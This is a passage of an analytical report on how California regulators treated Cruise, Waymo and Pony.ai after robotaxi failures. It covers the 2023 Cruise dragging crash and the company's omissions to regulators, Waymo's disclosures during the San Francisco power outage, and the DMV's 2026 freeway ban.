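| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane. The car predicts that she will be clear in time and accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan point to a possible collision, which its software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, then recognizes her only intermittently until −0.3 |
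| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her and registers a side impact |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car starts the pullover maneuver |
| Within +5 | Remote staff connect while the car is already moving |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car misread the collision because its software inferred the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. Just before impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the laser sensors used for this tracking. The sensors detected only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error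 kept it from detecting this, so it drove off to reach that lane.

Exponent found that the failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person. This makes the design look worse, since the car could drive away by itself after a side impact with something it treated as a person. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff. He suspects that Cruise wanted it to move quickly because people had complained about stalled cars blocking streets, although Exponent's redacted report does not give that reason. The pullover could have continued for 100 feet, but it ended at about 20 because one wheel was slipping against the woman's body, which the software registered as a fault. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time.

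Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman points out that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking the moment she entered its lane. Braking with no delay is a demanding standard, even for a computer. But Koopman also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the car sped up. They agree about the pullover, which is all the DMV relied on. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation."

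The DMV drew a general conclusion from a single crash, which is more reasonable for software than for human drivers because every car in the fleet can repeat the same mistake. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that all 950 of its driverless systems had the defect, and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare, but Koopman notes that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles. Cruise reached this estimate two days after the suspension, so the DMV acted without it.

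Cruise's wider record with pedestrians was less alarming. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analyzed 2,759 reports from Cruise and found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision. The agency closed the investigation, without declaring the cars safe, because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had any cars on public roads.

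### Whether candor decided the suspension

The DMV had already restricted Cruise once that year because of how its cars behaved. On August 11, the day after the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion in San Francisco, nearly a dozen of its cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood. Cruise blamed overloaded cell networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here*. A few days later, another of its cars got stuck in wet concrete. Hull (2023) reported that on the night of August 17, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the car's passenger.

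The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. In a statement that Mission Local (2023) published, the agency cited "concerning incidents" and said Cruise had agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the agency finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action. Cruise's agreement probably explains how the DMV got a partial restriction that its rules did not mention.

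The fleet cut shows that the DMV was willing to act on performance alone, so the performance ground it cited for the October suspension was probably not a pretext. But after a run of failures and an injured passenger, the agency negotiated a smaller fleet and let Cruise keep its permits. Cruise had also kept them after one of its cars hit a city bus in March, a crash it reported to NHTSA the next day, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Neither crash closely matches the one in October, because neither car drove on with a person trapped underneath.

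The timing of the October orders suggests that candor was the deciding factor. In August the DMV acted within a day, but it had the full video of the dragging for 11 days before it suspended the permits. An order takes more preparation than a request, and the agency was still asking questions, which may explain some of the delay. But on October 16, three days after the full video arrived, a DMV official reportedly told Cruise's Jose Alvarado that the agency wanted to close out the crash before turning to Cruise's request to run more cars, its "ramp up plan."

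Officials were also angry. After the October 16 meeting, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise's Prashanthi Raman that they felt "punked." A week later, a political consultant relayed from the Governor's Office that the DMV did not believe it had seen the full video and was considering revocation. Cruise heard this thirdhand, but the DMV suspended the permits the next day.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the "direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound." That judgment deserves less weight than it has received. The firm interviewed no one at the DMV and did not examine whether the cars were safe, so it could not compare the two grounds for the suspension. Its conclusion also suited Cruise, which could replace its executives more easily than its technology. Koopman (2024), who had no such interest, wrote in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the suspension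 was "arguably" more a response to the DMV's feeling duped than to the facts of the crash. But he was relying on Quinn Emanuel's account.

Some evidence from inside Cruise suggests that the driving mattered more than the omission. On the day of the suspension, Bleich told the chief operating officer that the DMV's "main concern" was that the car had not distinguished a person from another object underneath it. He listed Cruise's failure to emphasize the second movement after that. Even at the angry October 16 meeting, officials asked why the car had moved, whether remote staff were connected and whether the car had decided to move on its own. Most of the DMV's conditions for reinstatement also concerned the car.

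Either ground was legally enough for an immediate suspension. Most likely, the dragging gave the DMV reason to act and the omission ruled out a milder response. A negotiated limit like the one in August requires the regulator to trust the company's data while it investigates, and by late October the DMV had little reason to trust Cruise's. But the omission mattered as much as it did because Cruise had left out the dragging. If the car had rolled forward without hurting anyone, the DMV would probably not have suspended the permits over Cruise's failure to mention it.

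Nobody can know what the DMV would have done if Cruise had described the dragging on October 3. It might have suspended the permits that week, asked for another fleet cut, or waited for a software fix. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon and opened an investigation 13 days later, but its response is a poor guide because it had no permit to suspend.

A candid briefing would also have raised the question of why the cars were still running. According to Luu's notes, if NHTSA asked whether Cruise had stopped the fleet, Cruise planned to answer that it had not, and that it had "not identified a fault" in the car's response. If Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging and then given that answer, it might have lost its permits on the performance ground alone, perhaps three weeks sooner. Koopman thinks Cruise would have had more credibility with regulators if it had stopped the fleet voluntarily,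 an option its leaders had rejected on October 3.

### The penalties

| Action | Date | Legal basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 950 driverless systems | November 2023 | Federal rule on reporting safety defects (49 CFR 573.6) | No fine |
| CPUC settlement | June 2024 | Order to show cause over incomplete information and misleading public comments | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | Safety Act provisions on required reports and civil penalties (49 U.S.C. 30166 and 30165) | $1.5 million |
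| Deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 | Criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA | $500,000 |

Only the recall concerned how the cars drove. Cruise filed it voluntarily on November 2, 2023, within a month of the crash, and reported that it had a software update that would have kept the car stationary after its first stop. The other three actions, which cost Cruise about $2.1 million in total, punished it for what it had said or left out.

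The California Public Utilities Commission opened its case with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why the commission should not penalize it. Cruise offered $75,000 and later raised its offer to the maximum, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). According to SFist (2024), the commission declined the San Francisco transit agency's request for an independent investigation and relied instead on a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired.

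NHTSA penalized Cruise for the two written crash reports that omitted the dragging. It treated the omission as a violation even though it already had the video. The settlement also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years, extendable to three, on where its cars drove, its software changes, its known traffic violations, and the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. NHTSA does not license robotaxis, but the settlement gave it nearly continuous supervision of one operator.

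In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years in return for the fine, a safety compliance program, annual reports and continued cooperation. They can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it had considered Cruise's internal investigation, its decision to publish the findings, and the departure of the employees responsible. Cruise's later openness therefore earned it some leniency, although the company offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation.

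Quinn Emanuel had not found an intent to mislead. Cruise's admission conflicts with that conclusion more over the written report than over the oral briefing, because prosecutors accepted that technical problems had kept Cruise employees from showing NHTSA the dragging, and they based the charge on the report filed that afternoon. The charge uses the wording of section 1519 of the federal criminal code, which also covers an intent merely to influence an investigation. That is broader than an intent to mislead. A company that words a report to make its car look better might intend to influence an investigation without expecting to hide a video that the investigators already have. This could reconcile Cruise's admission with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, but no trial tested it, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent they meant.

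### The end of Cruise

The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. SFist reports that the company paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times the three fines combined. Before the crash, GM had forecast that Cruise could generate $50 billion in revenue by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023), and Cruise had planned to operate in more than a dozen cities in 2024 (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

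The suspension covered only California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. In its recall report, the company attributed the pause to its new risk estimate, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust, among other factors. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators also left, and Cruise separately laid off nearly a quarter of its employees in December.

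Cruise restarted supervised driving on May 14, 2024, almost seven months after the suspension, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). It was testing with safety drivers in Arizona that year and had announced plans to drive cars manually in two Silicon Valley cities, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). It never resumed driverless service in California. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

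Only part of this was due to the omission. The settlement compensated the woman for her injury, the recall repaired a fault, and GM was dropping an expensive business that still had no driverless service more than a year after the crash. But the suspension began that long gap in service, and it did far more damage than the fines. The CPUC's penalty of $7,500 a day would hardly have deterred a company with Cruise's plans from hiding a bad crash. The threat of losing its permits gave Cruise a much stronger reason to be candid, provided it expected the DMV to find out.

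## How Waymo disclosed its failures while its permits grew

When the DMV suspended Cruise in October 2023, Waymo held the same permission Cruise had just lost, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour, with no cap on its fleet. The CPUC had voted 3 to 1 on August 10 to approve both companies' requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) describes. Three years later, Waymo had permission to run paid driverless service in 18 California counties, and Cruise's robotaxi business no longer existed.

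The CPUC never gave candor as a reason for approving anything, so Waymo's permits may not have been a reward for it. Waymo has also been only partly candid. It publishes a lot about its safety and has publicly explained some of its failures, but it has fought to keep records from the public, and outsiders noticed some of its failures before it acted on them.

### How the permits grew

When Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides, it could already charge for rides with a safety driver and give free rides without one. For each later expansion, the DMV approved a larger operating area, and then CPUC staff approved an updated Passenger Safety Plan, which describes how the company will protect its riders. The dates below come mostly from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

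| Area | DMV approval | Request to CPUC | CPUC approval | Formal protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | One, from San Francisco agencies |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | Five |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | None |
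| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | Two |

The DMV approved the Los Angeles expansion less than three months after suspending Cruise, so it evidently did not treat Cruise's conduct as a reason to hold back the whole industry. The 2026 approval was the largest. It added San Diego and Sacramento and more than tripled the service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robo-taxis across 18 counties*.

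The 2026 expansion also took the longest to approve, at 198 days, compared with 42 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Waymo had filed the request five weeks after its cars stalled across San Francisco in a power outage, and CPUC staff later asked for more information about such disruptions, so the outage may have slowed the approval. But the commission often holds requests for further review, according to its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, and staff also had questions about children riding alone.

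### The reasons the CPUC gave

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved paid driverless service because Waymo's application was complete and its safety plan was reasonable. The commission also wrote that Waymo had "maintained a good safety record." Reports to NHTSA through mid-March 2023 showed no injuries in collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars in California. But the commission explained that its rules set no performance criteria for the cars and did not make a permit depend on past performance.

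San Francisco's agencies calculated that Waymo's cars, including those with safety drivers, appeared to have a higher rate of injury collisions than average human drivers. The CPUC found that this analysis lacked rigor. It pointed out that all four collisions the city seemed to be counting had happened with a safety driver present, and that in three of them a human driver had rear-ended the Waymo car. In the fourth, "according to Waymo's account," nothing had touched the Waymo car.

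The commission was probably right about those collisions. But its answer to the city relied partly on narratives that Waymo had written for NHTSA, and two months later Cruise left the dragging out of its own narrative on the same form. The city's more basic complaint was that Waymo had redacted its operating data. The city had recorded fewer blocked streets involving Waymo than involving other companies, but without that data it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less.

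On the same day, the commission approved Cruise's expansion in nearly identical terms. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) found that Cruise, too, had met the requirements and submitted a complete plan that reasonably addressed its service. The CPUC's review in August had not detected whatever separated the two companies that October. In the CPUC's announcement, Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the data to judge these cars against human drivers did not yet exist.

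The later approvals were even narrower in scope. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), staff wrote that they were deciding only whether the updated safety plan met the commission's requirements. They praised Waymo's attention to "continuous evaluation and improvement," but did not mention Cruise or compare the two companies' honesty. Staff also ruled several objections out of scope: Los Angeles wanted more data and more local control, San Mateo County wanted hearings, and San Francisco's taxi drivers argued that the plan neglected firefighters and police.

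Four of the protesters appealed, and the commission upheld the approval that June. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) described the staff's review as ministerial, meaning that staff checked the plan against a list and had no wider discretion. It also suggested that problems with first responders might be a matter for the DMV.

San Diego's transit agency got a similar answer in 2026 when it warned that Waymo's cars could block buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage as an example. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions, found its answer responsive, and approved the expansion.

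The DMV made the safety decision. The CPUC's letters give the dates of the DMV's approvals but not its reasoning. Waymo's driving record could have strongly influenced the DMV, and so could its reputation for honesty, since the agency relies so much on what companies submit.

### What Waymo publishes and what it withholds

Waymo's case that it drives well rests mostly on research by its own staff. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January of that year, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and calculated the human rates from police-reported crashes and mileage for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same areas. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes per mile in all three categories studied: those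 with any reported injury, those with an airbag deployment, and those with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was 96 percent, for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

These differences are so large that it would take many missing crashes to erase them, and other researchers can check the crash counts because NHTSA publishes the reports. But Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports, and its employees chose the comparison group, so evidence of good driving depends partly on candor. There is no sign that Waymo left injuries out of its reports the way Cruise left out the dragging, but if it had, the study would have made its cars look safer than they were.

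Waymo has been less open about its permit applications. In January 2022 it sued the DMV to stop the agency from releasing parts of an application that someone had requested under the public records law. Those parts included details of how Waymo would handle emergencies and how it analyzed crashes. Waymo called them trade secrets, and a Sacramento judge granted an injunction the following month. Waymo also claims confidentiality for parts of its quarterly reports to the CPUC.

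The regulators had the material, so none of this was a lapse in candor toward them, but cities, researchers and injured people could not check it. The Cruise case showed the value of such outside checks, when a city fire official asked the question that NHTSA, the DMV and the Highway Patrol had not asked.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed, and wait for a reply. During the outage, too many cars sent requests at once. The timeline below combines the account that Waymo (2026) filed with the CPUC and the one that the city's transport agency filed two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

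| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| About 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation that caused the outage find a Waymo car blocking traffic and spend time moving it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal |
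| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports to the city about stuck driverless cars peak |

The city's dispatchers seem to have understood the problem before Waymo acted on it. They called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

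According to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the stalled cars were all over social media by that evening, and a California regulator was looking into them within three days. Waymo could not have hidden the stalled cars, so its candor is better judged by how much it explained. On December 23 it published *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), an account of its operations during the outage. Waymo described the backlog of requests and admitted that the delays had added to congestion, but also pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

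Waymo was slower to disclose how many cars had stopped. On January 6, 2026, a CPUC judge asked for the number, duration and causes of the stoppages, and their effect on emergency services. Three days later, at a public conference on the commission's new rules, Waymo claimed the stoppage data was confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) called the company "tight-lipped."

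On January 30, 41 days after the outage, Waymo changed its mind and disclosed the numbers. It had operated 829 cars in the affected area, and they had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they needed outside help to proceed. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo retrieved the rest manually. It cautioned, reasonably, that the count could include ordinary traffic delays. It also wrote that it was giving up confidentiality only this once.

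Waymo's filing still omitted some of the worst facts. It gave no locations, and no durations beyond the two-minute threshold. Waymo declined to "speculate" about the experience of first responders and mentioned two cases in which they had moved its cars. The city had records of first responders moving at least four driverless cars, of the delayed ambulance, and of seven incidents in which Waymo cars had blocked public transit, one of them for 41 minutes. San Francisco acknowledged that its records were incomplete and that it could not always separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. But dispatchers had told Waymo's hotline about the ambulance while it was stuck, so the company had some basis for reporting more.

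After the outage, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark signals and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. It then argued that the outage raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans, with drills and data on stoppages. City supervisors questioned Waymo again in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

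The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith gave Waymo credit for explaining the outage publicly, but he objected in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), a letter to three senators, that Waymo should have seen it coming. A year earlier, a federal advisory committee had warned that driverless cars might fail at dark signals and stop in dangerous places when a power outage slowed their contact with remote staff. Smith had been the committee's vice-chair and so had reason to think its warning important, but it describes the December failure almost exactly. He also thought Waymo exaggerated in calling the event severe, since an earthquake could knock out power and cell service across a whole region, at a time when there are many more robotaxis.

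Waymo also had its own warning on June 8, 2025. While the city's emergency center was active, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. The hotline failed again six months later. This is a failure of preparation more than of candor, but Smith argues that the two are related. He told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) that a trustworthy company explains what it has learned more broadly from a failure, because one unforeseen risk usually points to others that it could foresee. His letter gives a second example. After Cruise's crash, he assumed that every company would make its cars able to detect someone underneath them, but Waymo's cars have since killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that made him doubt it.

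### School buses, a child in Santa Monica, and remote staff abroad

Outsiders also revealed the school bus violations. In the fall of 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing news coverage of it. The Austin school district found more violations using its bus cameras and asked Waymo to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off hours, but Waymo refused. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not require it to tell the agency about them.

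Waymo recalled its software that December, and said it had finished installing the correction on November 17. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix.

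Waymo may have believed that its fix worked, so the fix's failure does not show that Waymo misled anyone. But a regulator that relied on Waymo's word would have closed the matter a year too early. The DMV approved Waymo's largest expansion four days after the failed fix.

The closest comparison with Cruise is the crash of January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and it published an account the following week. Waymo wrote that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, stayed stopped, and then moved to the side of the road, where it remained until police let it leave. Waymo described what its car did after the collision, which Cruise had failed to do.

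Waymo also claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The figure came from Waymo's own model and did not settle whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. Waymo's prompt report did not prevent the investigation, and should not have, but it let the agency start with the main facts.

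Waymo was less forthcoming about its remote staff. At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged under questioning that some of them work in the Philippines. No rule had required Waymo to disclose this, and it seems to have waited until a senator asked. The workers' location matters because the cars can depend on them in an emergency, as they did in December. Smith testified at the same hearing that local officials want remote assistants to be in the state where the cars operate.

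### Did candor earn Waymo its permits?

Waymo was more candid than Cruise in these cases. It reported the Santa Monica crash promptly, and nothing it said about the outage has proved false. But it tended to explain how a failure had happened before disclosing its scale, and some details came out only when officials pressed for them.

Waymo's permits don't closely follow its record of disclosure. CPUC staff approved safety plans that were complete, as their rules required, and the commission had approved Cruise's by the same standard in August 2023. The DMV had to be satisfied that the cars were safe, and Waymo's crash data was better evidence of that than its disclosures were. Waymo's driving probably explains more of its growth than its candor does. Waymo also hasn't faced the test of candor that Cruise failed, because everyone in San Francisco could see the stalled cars, and Waymo has never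 had to tell California about a dragging that the regulator had missed.

Seeking permits may also have made Waymo more candid. It released the outage figures two days after it asked the CPUC for its largest expansion. The judge's schedule already required the answers, which may explain the timing, but it doesn't explain why Waymo dropped its claim of confidentiality. San Francisco's agencies told the commission that companies had cooperated best with them "when a permitting decision is pending." If that is right, a regulator gets more information from an operator that still wants something from it, and should expect less once the operator's permit covers the whole state.

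Waymo has kept reporting problems with its cars since the August approval. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The DMV had already ordered the cars off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

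## Pony.ai and Waymo's freeway ban: permits restricted over how the cars drove

Candor is not enough to protect a permit. The DMV has also restricted companies without accusing them of hiding anything. In 2021 it suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, after one of its cars hit a road divider. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from every freeway in the state.

### Pony.ai's two permits

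In October 2021, a Pony.ai car being tested without a driver in Fremont, California, hit a center divider and a traffic sign because of an error in one of its diagnostic functions. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ slightly. The function could incorrectly treat this harmless difference as a sign that the car had lost track of its location. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

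This account comes from the California State Assembly, which took it from an earlier policy report. The Assembly adds that the DMV acted "swiftly" after learning of the crash. The DMV probably learned of it from Pony.ai, because companies with testing permits already had to report their crashes to the agency. NHTSA's reporting order also covered the crash because the system had been running less than 30 seconds before impact, although it was off when the car hit.

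NHTSA investigated, and the case ended with a recall of three vehicles. The agency recognized that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately, accepted the correction as sufficient, and did not require the cars to stay off the road permanently. A secondhand summary of the case contains no hint of concealment, though it is weak evidence of how open Pony.ai was. The DMV had already taken away the company's permission to test without a driver, evidently without needing signs of concealment to do so.

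Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers until 2022, when it lost that permit too because it had let people with violations on their driving records test its cars. The rules then barred anyone from test driving who had been licensed for under three years, had more than one violation point, had committed a drunk-driving offense in the past decade, or had caused a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. By the end of the year Pony.ai had permission to test again, but only with a safety driver, and it later moved its operations out of California.

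The 2022 decision judged the company's competence as an operator more than its honesty, so it doesn't fit neatly under performance or misrepresentation. The software had done nothing new. The DMV's complaint was that the company had not properly supervised the people responsible for catching the software's mistakes. Competence and honesty can overlap, since California makes companies certify that their test drivers are competent, and a company that doesn't check its drivers' records can certify something false without knowing it.

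### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by the following April its cars were driving into closed lanes. The events through June in this table come from Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the later ones come from *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

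| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves how the cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving again |
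| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the new software and, from June 25, begins returning to freeways |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
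| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public |

Waymo gave NHTSA two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognize a construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, so a car could drive between the cones to avoid it. The new software was supposed to recognize the zones better, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the report describes this only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped on Interstate 280, where the problem was a line of police cars.

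Waymo was fairly candid with NHTSA in the spring, reporting the number, locations and causes of the incidents even though there had been no crashes. It told the public less. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo attributed its May pause in freeway rides to "recent technical learnings" and cited no specific incident. The details became public when NHTSA disclosed the recall on June 17.

It is less clear what the DMV did in May. The agency later referred to "a prior restriction" after the May 18 incidents but didn't say who had imposed it. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted" freeway operations. An Assembly paper for a June 8 hearing partly supports Waymo's account. In it, the Assembly named only Pony.ai and Cruise as companies the DMV had acted against. It would probably have mentioned a formal order against Waymo from three weeks earlier, since the hearing was about the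 DMV's new power to issue such orders. But the DMV may have informally agreed on limits with Waymo, as it had with Cruise in August 2023.

### The order of November 11

The DMV based the ban on "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" where people and equipment were present. A spokesperson told KQED that the Interstate 280 incident also contributed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The agency found an "imminent hazard," which let it act without the usual 30 days' notice.

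Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it has long cited its overall record, which it puts at 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That record is relevant to whether Waymo should be on the road at all, but it gives little reassurance to a construction crew in a closed lane if the cars keep driving into closed lanes. Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That is hard to accept, because NHTSA had counted 13 incursions in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), and the three cars on November 5 all entered the same closure, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

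The ban covers paid rides and driverless testing, and it has no end date. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the roads they are built for before the ban is lifted. The DMV will then decide whether the corrections work. This test is tougher than the wording of the 2026 rules, which requires a description of corrective steps to reinstate a suspended testing permit.

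In its statement to reporters, the DMV did not accuse Waymo of withholding anything or say how it had learned of the incidents. Waymo may have had no duty to report them promptly, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything or getting stuck doesn't clearly belong in either NHTSA's crash reports or California's quarterly reports.

The DMV had other possible sources for the Interstate 280 incident. Highway Patrol officers were there and could have issued a notice of noncompliance, which Waymo would have had to forward to the DMV. A widely shared video also showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down. The Assembly wrote in June that the DMV had known about many earlier stalled cars only from social media and the news, so it could easily have learned of this incident the same way. The November incidents also reveal little about Waymo's candor,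 because police and the public had seen at least one of them.

The DMV was not especially open either. It had announced Cruise's suspension on the day it took effect, but the public learned of Waymo's ban six days after it took effect, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. The DMV confirmed the restriction by email the same day, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's explained the delay.

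The delay could have mattered outside California. Waymo also used freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and by November 17 it had paused freeway rides there too. It did not say when that pause began, so its cars may have stayed on those freeways for several days after California found them to be an imminent hazard.

### Why Waymo lost only its freeways

Cruise and Pony.ai both lost permission for all driverless driving in California. Waymo kept its driverless service on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week nationwide.

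| | Pony.ai, 2021 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Car hit a divider and a sign | Pedestrian seriously injured | No reported injuries or collisions |
| State of the fix | Made immediately | Announced after the suspension | June fix had not prevented new incidents |
| Alleged lack of candor | None known | Yes | None in the DMV's statement |
| Formal powers of the DMV | Suspend or revoke | Suspend or revoke | Suspend, revoke or restrict |
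| What the company lost | All driverless testing | All driverless testing and service | Driverless driving on freeways |
| What it kept | Testing with a safety driver | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless service on other roads, and freeway testing with a person at the wheel |

The severity of the harm could explain why the DMV treated Cruise more harshly than Waymo, but it can't explain the DMV's action against Pony.ai, whose car hit only a divider and a sign. A lack of cooperation can't explain the action against Pony.ai or Waymo either. Pony.ai corrected its code at once and still lost its permit. Waymo restricted its own cars twice and recalled their software, but the DMV stepped in because the incursions had continued.

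The new legal powers explain more, because they let the DMV impose a partial limit on Waymo without the company's consent. The Assembly describes the new restrictions as mirroring the fleet cut that Cruise had accepted voluntarily. The DMV's choice of a partial limit is therefore weaker evidence that it trusted Waymo than it would have been in 2023.

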